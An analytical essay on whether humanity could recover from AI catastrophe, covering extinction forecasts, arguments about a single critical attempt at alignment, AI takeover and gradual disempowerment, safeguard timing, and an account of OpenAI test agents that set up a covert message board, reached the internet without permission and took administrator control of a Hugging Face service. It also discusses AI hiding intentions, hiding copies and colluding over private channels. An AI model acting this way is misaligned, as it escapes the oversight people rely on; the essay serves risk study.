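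AI adds the possibility of an opponent that attacks the layers on purpose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "agency risk" for cases where someone or something deliberately tries to reach every person. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI system might anticipate plans for survival and interfere with them. In such a case, we could infer little about *e* from a low failure rate in past natural disasters.

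### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

When the same people forecast both AI catastrophe and AI extinction, their answers give a rough idea of what share of catastrophes they expect to end in extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters debated one another and revised their estimates. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast.

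| Group | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The forecasts imply that between about a fifth and a quarter of AI catastrophes by 2100 would end in extinction. If these forecasts are right, *Q* is at most about 75 to 82 per cent. It would be lower if some of the remaining catastrophes led to irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, which these questions did not cover. The share ending in extinction grows with time in both groups' forecasts, perhaps because forecasters expected later AI systems to be better at overcoming human defences. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*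 suggests that participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

The same essay compares the tournament's forecasts of extinction from all causes with Ord's estimate of 16 per cent, which is 16 times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which also includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, so some of the gap may come from the different definitions.

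Even the implied share is only a rough guide, because the person with the median forecast for catastrophe need not be the person with the median forecast for extinction. Imagine three forecasters:

- Ana gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and extinction 0.9 per cent, a share of 90 per cent.
- Ben gives catastrophe 10 per cent and extinction 0.1 per cent, a share of 1 per cent.
- Carla gives catastrophe 20 per cent and extinction 10 per cent, a share of 50 per cent.

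The median forecasts are 10 per cent for catastrophe and 0.9 per cent for extinction. Dividing the second by the first gives a 9 per cent chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction. When the same ratio is calculated for each of the three forecasters separately, the median is 50 per cent, and none of the three is close to 9 per cent.

The tournament is also old, having ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 per cent. The survey predates AI's mathematical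 successes that autumn, which make the slow scenario harder to believe.

The institute's summary contains no forecast of extinction, so it updates the estimate of P(*C*) but not of *Q*. It does offer a better way to calculate AI's share of all catastrophic risk. The institute divided each respondent's forecast for AI by the same person's forecast for all causes, and then took the median of those ratios, which was 67 per cent in the rapid scenario. Researchers could estimate *Q* in the same way, or ask each forecaster directly how likely people would be to regain a working civilisation and control over its direction after a catastrophe.

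Combining different surveys does not show what share of catastrophes would be unrecoverable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent. Dividing that by the 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in the slow scenario would give an impossible 250 per cent. The two figures are not comparable because they come from different groups, the researchers' question had no deadline, and people can lose control permanently without a catastrophe.

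The researchers also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. Their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the answers clustered around 10 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what humans have written. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk. Kauk also did not ask them how many catastrophes people could recover from.

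## Two arguments that recovery would be impossible

The forecasts give only odds, but two arguments offer explanations of what would prevent a recovery. In one, an AI system becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity and does, and people never get to try again. In the other, no single disaster defeats people, but they hand over so many tasks and decisions to AI that they can no longer correct it. Both involve a point of no return, which people may pass without noticing and after which no available action can prevent an existential catastrophe.

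### The case for a single attempt

The first argument comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at almost every mental task. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Their claim that nobody could recover from it has four premises:

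1. Methods for making AI safe must eventually work on a system that is able to defeat humanity.
2. Tests on weaker systems do not settle how that system will behave.
3. A capable adversary does not act until it can win.
4. Once it has won, people can retake nothing.

If all four are true, people will discover that their methods have failed only when it is too late to improve them.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, designed the lander to receive new software by radio so that they could correct errors remotely. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never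 regained contact. Anyone who plans to retrain a misaligned AI system or switch it off also risks losing the means of correcting errors if the system can interfere with the attempt.

### Many systems instead of one

The first premise seems to require a single all-powerful machine, and perhaps nobody will ever build one. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, examines this possibility using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries. AI agents could have such an advantage in four ways:

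- **Unilateral:** one agent could take over without help from any other.
- **Coordinated:** a group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlated:** many agents could disempower humanity by each seeking power within a short period, even without a common plan.
- **Long-term correlated:** the same could happen over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever having a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But the rest of the world may need AI to do this. Stopping a superintelligent hacker, for example, might require a superintelligent security system. As people rely more on such systems, the systems' collective power grows, and so does the harm they could do by cooperating against people.

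Some writers are more hopeful about a world of many AIs. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks many systems could settle into a fairly stable mix of competition and cooperation. Barak's view that present misalignment is "bounded" also gives some reason to trust AI monitors.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would have only one real attempt at this arrangement too. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they accept that researchers could test it among weaker systems but say those tests would differ from the case that matters. Yudkowsky adds that superintelligences able to police one another could also negotiate, and could divide the world's resources among themselves without leaving any for humans. That argument assumes that nobody has aligned any of them. If even a few cared about people, they might insist that the deal protect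 humans.

Engineers could also make a deal harder to reach. Carlsmith points out that agents need a private way to communicate if they are to conspire, and that people might deny them one. Ordinary software whose properties people can verify could also do some of the guarding in place of AI agents, as could technologies that favour defenders.

Cutting communication between agents would not prevent correlated attempts to seek power. A war or a natural disaster could give many agents a reason to act at the same time, and seeing one agent rebel could encourage others to join in. If one agent escapes six months after another, people may have dealt with the first by then, but if it escapes only a few days later, they would face both. The first failure could therefore still be fatal even if there are many systems and none of them is all-powerful.

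### What tests on weaker systems can show

The second premise is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into Before, when no system or group of systems could kill everyone, and After, when one could. Researchers can safely test only the systems that exist Before. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would be a trustworthy dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. He may behave well, but the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, and nobody has offered him an army.

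Researchers might try to trick a model into believing that it could take over, then see what it does. But a model that can be fooled by fake weapons is less capable than one that can build real ones and understands them in detail. Researchers might also read the model's internal states to predict what it would do with real power. This would require a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not fully test that theory until an AI had real power.

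A theory can also pass thousands of tests and still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics gave accurate predictions for two centuries, but a spacecraft steered by it at close to the speed of light would go off course. The only early signs of error were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Even an excellent theory may not be enough. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but in 1993 it lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before the craft was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation, as Yudkowsky recounts, is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months. AI researchers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probe.

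But people do sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, and says engineers manage such things by practising in safer conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. The disagreement is therefore about how similar the practice can be. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) called failure on the "first really dangerous try" fatal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that researchers can learn nothing from earlier failures. Yudkowsky denies holding that second view in the 2026 essay. Both sides agree that people will learn something beforehand, but neither yet knows whether it will be enough.

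*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to avoid the jump from Before to After. Suppose developers can train AI agents to do research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and can still check that the agents follow instructions. The developers then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system builds a more capable successor, and so on, so each builder only has to align a system slightly more capable than itself.

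A weaker agent can supervise a stronger one if it knows something the stronger one does not. For example, it could ask the stronger agent to forecast past events without revealing the outcomes. It could also run many copies of itself to grade one successor's work.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this proposal in their book and argued that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, while an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until the problem was solved. The essay answers that developers could run thousands of trustworthy human-level researchers at once, and that it is not obvious why a thousand copies of a trustworthy agent would want to take over. One commenter raises the more practical objection that a computer can check whether a model cheated on a programming task by altering the tests, but nobody has an equally good check for whether a change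 to an AI has made it more trustworthy or only better at avoiding oversight.

If each of 50 generations has a 99 per cent chance of passing on good aims, the whole chain has only a 61 per cent chance of success. Raising the chance for each generation to 99.9 per cent raises the chance for the chain to 95 per cent. This assumes that any error is permanent. If later generations can find and repair the faults they inherit, the chain could become safer as it gets longer.

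Barak similarly argues in the essay on Windows on Theory that misalignment will probably either grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink but accepts that this remains to be seen.

More time with systems close to human level would help in either case. A reader of *The Problem* asked whether three years of work on such systems, before any became superintelligent, would change MIRI's conclusion. Those years would at least let researchers practise on systems more like the dangerous ones than today's are.

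Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI does not suggest a single "game over" threshold. However, that experience can't show whether such a threshold exists, because the lower rungs would be the same whether or not the top one explodes. Past models are better evidence about how much behaviour changes from one model to the next. If each new model behaves much as researchers predicted from the last, a sudden change at the top becomes less likely, though not impossible.

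### Whether a hostile system would wait

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it can win, just as someone planning to steal a billion dollars has good reason not to steal ten dollars first. In *Will there be warning shots?* they conclude that any disaster that leaves people able to respond will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence.

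AI systems' abilities are uneven, so some may act too early. A system skilled at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how governments respond might badly overestimate its chances. A system might also act early for a good reason. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning now and a 90 per cent chance next year, and that a failed attempt would ruin its prospects. It should wait only if it has more than a one-in-nine chance of still operating next year with the same aims. Developers often replace their models, so a system might think its chance is lower than that. If it expected its successor to share its aims, though, it could leave the attempt to that successor.

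An early attempt would be a warning shot (discussed in a later section), giving people evidence and a chance to respond. But they might not learn the right lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Its failures may look like minor faults, and developers may train away the visible behaviour without finding the cause.

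Patience also requires a system to have lasting hidden aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes sign language. Most researchers who analysed the apes' signing failed to rule out the simpler explanation that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Experiments on AI need to rule out simpler explanations too. For example, a model that resists shutdown in a test might be pursuing a long-term plan or only trying to finish its assigned task.

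One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says the crux is what kind of system failed alignment produces. If the system secretly wants power, people may not survive the first serious failure, but if it cheats on its tasks or misunderstands them, they will see many failures and survive most of them. Present models mostly fit the second description, according to Barak, but a power-seeking system that was willing to wait would try to appear to fit it too.

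### Whether people could take anything back

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity has essentially already lost once it faces a rogue superintelligence. Governments usually restrain enemies by threatening to punish them, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this would work on an uncontrolled AI. Once a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, lawsuits or even bombs may do little to deter it.

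Until then, it depends on a physical world that people largely control. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Barak notes on Windows on Theory that knowledge alone is not enough to use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, manufacture the weapons and distribute them undetected. Defenders may be able to stay ahead if they have much more computing power than attackers and use it wisely. But Barak also recognises that a much more intelligent opponent could predict people's plans and make moves that they did not know were possible.

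The book answers such objections in a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, its topics include how an AI inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. In the book's story of the virus, people hand over the resources themselves, so the system can move as fast as they are willing to go.

It might not need superintelligence either. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which millions of AIs with roughly human abilities control large parts of the economy and many weapons. These AIs would already have the factories and power stations that a newly escaped agent lacks. The physical objection is therefore much stronger now than it would be late in the AI transition.

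Human helpers would make a takeover easier still. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who already have some power could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and that this danger would probably come before that of AI seizing power for itself. The people who had seized power would then control a later superintelligence, so others could not ask it to restore the balance.

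### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a sudden contest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption usually takes decades. For example, factories gained little from electricity until owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

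Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because people demand evidence first. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions more cautious. On this view, if an AI interpreted its instructions in a dangerously literal way, people would notice the fault in small tasks long before they trusted it with large ones.

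A deceptive system could pass the small tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. That is reasonable if people can survive the first serious deception, so the question is again whether they can learn enough from weaker systems.

Slow adoption also protects some places better than others. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use one in its own research on the day its training ends. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, came from a system that OpenAI was testing. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect that most of the economy will have time to correct mistakes, but those reasons are weaker for the few laboratories where the most powerful systems will appear first.

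### What each hope denies

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity could survive. They begin with two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one of these claims is false, and they describe four "survival stories" in which one is. The table compares each story with the argument that there is no second attempt.

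| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What it denies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science proves too hard | Anyone will build a system able to defeat humanity | AI has improved quickly and may speed up its own progress |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research | Anyone will build such a system | Each developer gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have no wish to destroy humanity | Methods developed on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones | AIs and people may compete for resources and control |
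| Oversight | People detect and disable hostile systems | A hostile system can hide until it wins | Small risks add up over time |

Cappelen and colleagues count the hope that many AIs will hold one another in check as a form of oversight. The alignment story does not require AI systems to love people. It would be enough for them to be indifferent, caring only about obscure mathematics, for example. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifference would last, because companies would have no use for indifferent systems and would go back to building ones that did as they were told.

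In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reduces the ways humanity could survive to three: a technical obstacle stops progress, alignment turns out to be easy, or people halt the race with an effective moratorium. These can be combined. For instance, a technical obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem.

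Häggström takes all three possibilities seriously, and is less dismissive of easy alignment than Yudkowsky and Soares are, because he thinks everyone may be confused about so difficult a question. But people who oppose a moratorium are implicitly betting on one of the other two, and he wants them to state how confident they are. This is a fair request, though the list leaves out other reasons they might have, such as relying on oversight or, like Narayanan and Kapoor, on slow adoption.

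Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection and multiply their chances of failing, much as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do with their three layers. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of working, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance. These figures are only examples, but somebody who considers the danger negligible must be very confident in at least one story, or fairly confident in several.

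Their "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic long-term fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It is not quite the opposite of recovery, because a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives would be neither destruction nor recovery.

The figures also refer to survival over a few thousand years, which is a very hard test for oversight. Even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would more likely than not destroy humanity within 1,000 years. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent per decade and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to fluctuate, because each new ability may be dangerous until safety methods catch up.

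If every hope in the table fails and all four premises of the argument are true, humanity cannot recover from a failure of alignment in a system, or group of systems, with a decisive strategic advantage. In the notation used earlier, *Q* is zero for that kind of catastrophe. *Q* could still be above zero for a pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help, or for the escape of a weaker agent. The premises also don't show that alignment will fail, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately. According to Lawfare's review of their book, they leave unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

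### Losing control without a defeat

The second argument does not need a superintelligence, a hostile plan or a decisive battle. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Its steps are roughly these:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, custom and consent.
2. AI will increasingly replace people in these roles, and competition will push institutions to let it.
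3. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
4. Losses in one area will make losses in others harder to repair, until people can no longer reverse the process.

States with large oil revenues are a partial comparison, because they depend less on their taxpayers and often have less reason to listen to them. If a government drew most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines as clerks and police, it would depend on its citizens even less, and strikes and mass resignations would lose most of their effect.

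The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related process in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are abrupt events such as a takeover by superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may lose their influence without any such shock, while the economy grows and basic services keep running.

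Barak's essay on Windows on Theory sketches an accumulative path. Job losses turn the public against AI, and resistance to new data centres makes computing power scarce. A terrorist attack that uses AI then frightens the US government into restricting new models, so the most capable ones serve only the laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it believes it has a temporary advantage. People could have changed course at almost any stage before the last, but each step made the next more likely.

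People might keep their influence even if nobody needed their labour, because they would still own the AI systems and could still vote. Barak expects that voters in a working democracy would make their government respond to widespread economic pain. But property and voting rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. If a few people owned most of the AI, they could spend part of their wealth on influencing the courts and legislatures meant to restrain them.

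They could also adopt AI more slowly, but competition makes this difficult, because a company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that does not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an AI race increases the risks of gradual disempowerment and accumulative catastrophe by making development faster and less cautious. The winner might lose control of what it had built. Cappelen and colleagues expect points of no return as AI becomes part of people's private lives, culture and economies, because each stage makes further development harder to resist.

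Well-aligned AI could notice the problem and help people solve it, but aligning each system with its owner would not be enough. An AI aligned with a company helps it beat its competitors, and the company may gain by replacing staff. Barak suggests giving strong AI systems to legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens so that they can keep watch on the powerful. This answers the argument more directly, because it gives people new influence to replace what they lose as workers.

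Societies have reversed deep concentrations of power before, for example by abolishing slavery. But reformers could usually withhold something that rulers needed, such as labour, taxes or military service. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would weaken that leverage.

The steps in these arguments make it plausible that correction will become harder as dependence on AI grows. It would become impossible only if dependence kept growing faster than people could build alternatives, or if the people who wanted to reverse that dependence lost the authority to do so. In either case, a long period without disasters would be no evidence of safety.

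### How the point of no return can pass unnoticed

A sudden defeat may be settled long before anyone can see it. A misaligned system might hide copies of itself around the world in March and attack in November. If nobody could have found enough of the copies to stop it, the point of no return would have been in March, even though life went on as normal until November. Carlsmith warns that people will not necessarily know when the first critical attempt is under way. The day a system becomes powerful enough to win might seem to its developers like an ordinary day of training.

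In the gradual case, the point can be hard to locate even in principle. A country might at first be able to run all its essential services without AI. Suppose the share it could run by hand falls by four percentage points each year, and its people need at least 60 per cent of the services to survive. The country reaches that limit after ten years, and after that a sudden shutdown of all its AI systems would be deadly.

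The country can still recover at this stage, because the government can train people again. In year 15, when the share has fallen to 40 per cent, a programme that restored five points a year would bring it back to 60 per cent in four years. The point of no return comes when no such programme can succeed, perhaps because the last people who could teach the old methods have died and no records remain, or because officials can no longer approve a budget that the AI systems advise against.

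Nothing has to break down on that day. Services may even be improving, since AI runs them better than people did. Someone who tracks only their quality will see steady progress and miss the decline in the country's ability to manage without AI.

### Evidence that correction is still possible

Both arguments would be easier to judge if people measured, before an emergency, how well they can correct AI. To test whether lessons from weak systems apply to stronger ones, researchers could predict in writing how the next model will behave, including when it believes nobody is watching, and compare the predictions with the results. Accurate predictions across several large jumps in ability would count against the second premise of the no-second-attempt argument, while repeated surprises, even harmless ones, would support it.

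Researchers could also train hidden aims into some models and ask colleagues who do not know which models were altered to find those aims. They could test whether AI systems can check one another by offering a monitoring model a reward for concealing another model's misconduct. These tests have the weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since a superintelligence might behave differently from the models tested. They are still useful because a method that cannot find planted aims is unlikely to find aims that a more capable system is trying to hide.

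Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is aligned or is hostile and waiting until it can win. A clumsy attempt to gain power would be more informative, because it would show that not every hostile system waits.

Gradual loss has to be measured differently, especially by how often people reverse a decision to rely on AI. An organisation could run an important service without AI for a day, record what went wrong, and repeat the exercise each year. If a hospital takes two hours to switch to working without AI one year and two days the next, it is losing the ability to switch, even if both exercises end well. Researchers could also retest clinicians who got worse at detecting tumours unaided after they began working with AI, to see whether practice restores the skill within weeks.

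Some reversals are better evidence than others. If a company drops an AI system because the system loses money, that shows only that the company can still follow its own interests. It would be more reassuring if a court made the company withdraw a profitable system, or if voters made a ministry give up one that its officials wanted to keep. In those cases people would have corrected an institution that had strong reasons to resist.

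## How much time there is, before an event and during one

Tests and drills of this kind help only if people carry them out in time. People have to build safeguards before a catastrophe, and once a failure begins, they have to stop it before its harm becomes irreversible. A society can meet one of these deadlines and miss the other. For example, a government might have ten quiet years to prepare and then take a week to approve a shutdown that could have worked only on the first day.

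### Being ready first

Suppose an event has the same chance *h* of happening each year, and a safeguard against it takes *L* years to build. The safeguard is ready in time if the event does not happen in any of those years, so the chance of being ready first is

(1 − *h*)^*L*.

The table gives this chance for two levels of risk and three building times.

| Yearly chance of the event | 6 months to build | 3 years to build | 10 years to build |
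|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 84% | 34% | 3% |

A safeguard that takes half a year to prepare, perhaps a rewritten emergency procedure, will probably be ready in time at either level of risk. One that takes ten years, such as new control equipment for a national power grid, has about a one in three chance of being ready in time at the lower risk and almost no chance at the higher one.

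The formula gives only the chance that a safeguard is ready in time, and the safeguard might still fail. It also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while AI is changing quickly. If the risk depends on AI progress rather than on the calendar, and progress doubles in speed, each year brings two years' worth of the old risk, so *h* rises from 10 to 19 per cent. The chance of finishing a three-year safeguard before an event then falls from 73 to 53 per cent.

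If AI also halved the time needed to build the safeguard, the chance would return to 73 per cent. But AI cannot speed up every part of the work equally. If one of the three years is spent on research that AI can do in half the time, and the other two on legislation, construction and training, the project still takes two and a half years and has a 59 per cent chance of being ready.

The same reasoning applies to slowing AI down. If AI progressed at half the original speed, a safeguard that takes three years to develop would have an 85 per cent chance of being ready in time, instead of 73 per cent. But if the slowdown also doubled the time needed to develop the safeguard, perhaps because researchers had to wait for stronger models to test it on, the chance would still be 73 per cent.

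### How fast AI is improving

Nobody can measure *h* directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The available evidence covers how quickly AI is improving and when people expect it to reach particular abilities.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported on November 5 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

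METR thought the true figure for the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that number very uncertain too. It was more confident in its conclusion, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

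METR measured ability at tasks whose results are easy to check, not the chance of a catastrophe. Progress on such tasks may be faster than progress in general. The comparison may also overstate the acceleration, because AI may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about possible obstacles several times and have little confidence in this conclusion.

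Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a model to finish training.

Part of the acceleration is hard to see from outside. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. METR's data also included models that Anthropic had not released. Even well-informed people had misjudged the pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

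Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves governments to plan around a figure they cannot check.

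### Warnings and forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. In early November the company told investors that it might soon reach this threshold, and on November 10 it said in an amended filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

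UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the earlier filing that it had not always recognised large accelerations at once and might fail to do so again. If a company notices an acceleration three months late, everyone who relies on its warning loses three months of preparation.

Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents gives more specific dates. According to The Korea Times, the Anthropic chief executive said on September 12, 2026, that without more work on safeguards, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. The warning is one executive's judgement of what agents might become able to do, so it cannot simply replace *h* in the formula.

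An outside panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone, the point at which AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

These dates do not contradict Amodei's. An AI system could be able to break into computers all over the world decades before it was a better lawyer, teacher and novelist than most professionals. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's findings and the autumn's mathematical results. If the 2050 milestone were the dangerous event, and equally likely to arrive in any year, *h* would be about 3 per cent and a safeguard that takes ten years to prepare would have a 74 per cent chance of being ready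 in time, but the dangerous abilities may well arrive before that milestone.

A planner who cannot choose between these views should calculate the chance under each and then average the results. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent. A ten-year safeguard then has a 19 per cent chance of being ready in time, whereas using the average *h* of 20 per cent would give 11 per cent. Nearly all of the 19 per cent comes from the case where *h* is 10 per cent. Slow projects are therefore worth starting, but a government also needs quick measures because an event may come before the slow projects are finished.

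### The response time during an event

Once a failure has begun, people have to detect it, confirm that it is real and serious, authorise action, and carry the action out. They can prevent irreversible harm only if

detection + confirmation + authorisation + action < *T*,

where each term is the time that step takes and *T* is the time from the start of the failure until its harm becomes irreversible.

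Delay is especially harmful when a failure grows by doubling. In this hypothetical example, a rogue program starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every six hours. Responders can deal with at most 1,000 computers, and the program passes that limit after about 60 hours. The table compares a quick response with one that officials authorise a day later.

| Step | Quick response: time taken | Computers at the end | Slow response: time taken | Computers at the end |
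|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 24 hours | 16 | 24 hours | 16 |
| Confirm | 12 hours | 64 | 12 hours | 64 |
| Authorise | 12 hours | 256 | 36 hours | 4,096 |
| Act | 6 hours | 512 | 6 hours | 8,192 |

The extra day makes the problem 16 times as large, which is more than the responders can handle. A day lost at any other step would have the same effect. Doubling the number of responders would gain only six hours, and having ten times as many would gain about 20, so in this example cutting a day from the approval procedure helps more than a tenfold increase in staff.

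Real failures do not keep doubling forever, because a program eventually runs out of computers it can enter. Some harm also becomes irreversible almost at once. If a thief publishes the weights of a dangerous model and thousands of people download them, nobody can get every copy back, however quickly the company responds. In such cases *T* is close to zero, and only preparation can help.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

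The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, shows how long each step can take. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was a research prototype it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

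Signs of trouble appeared long before the break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the agents' improvised message board to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

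On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and repaired it. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was, and the tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents were on the internet again.

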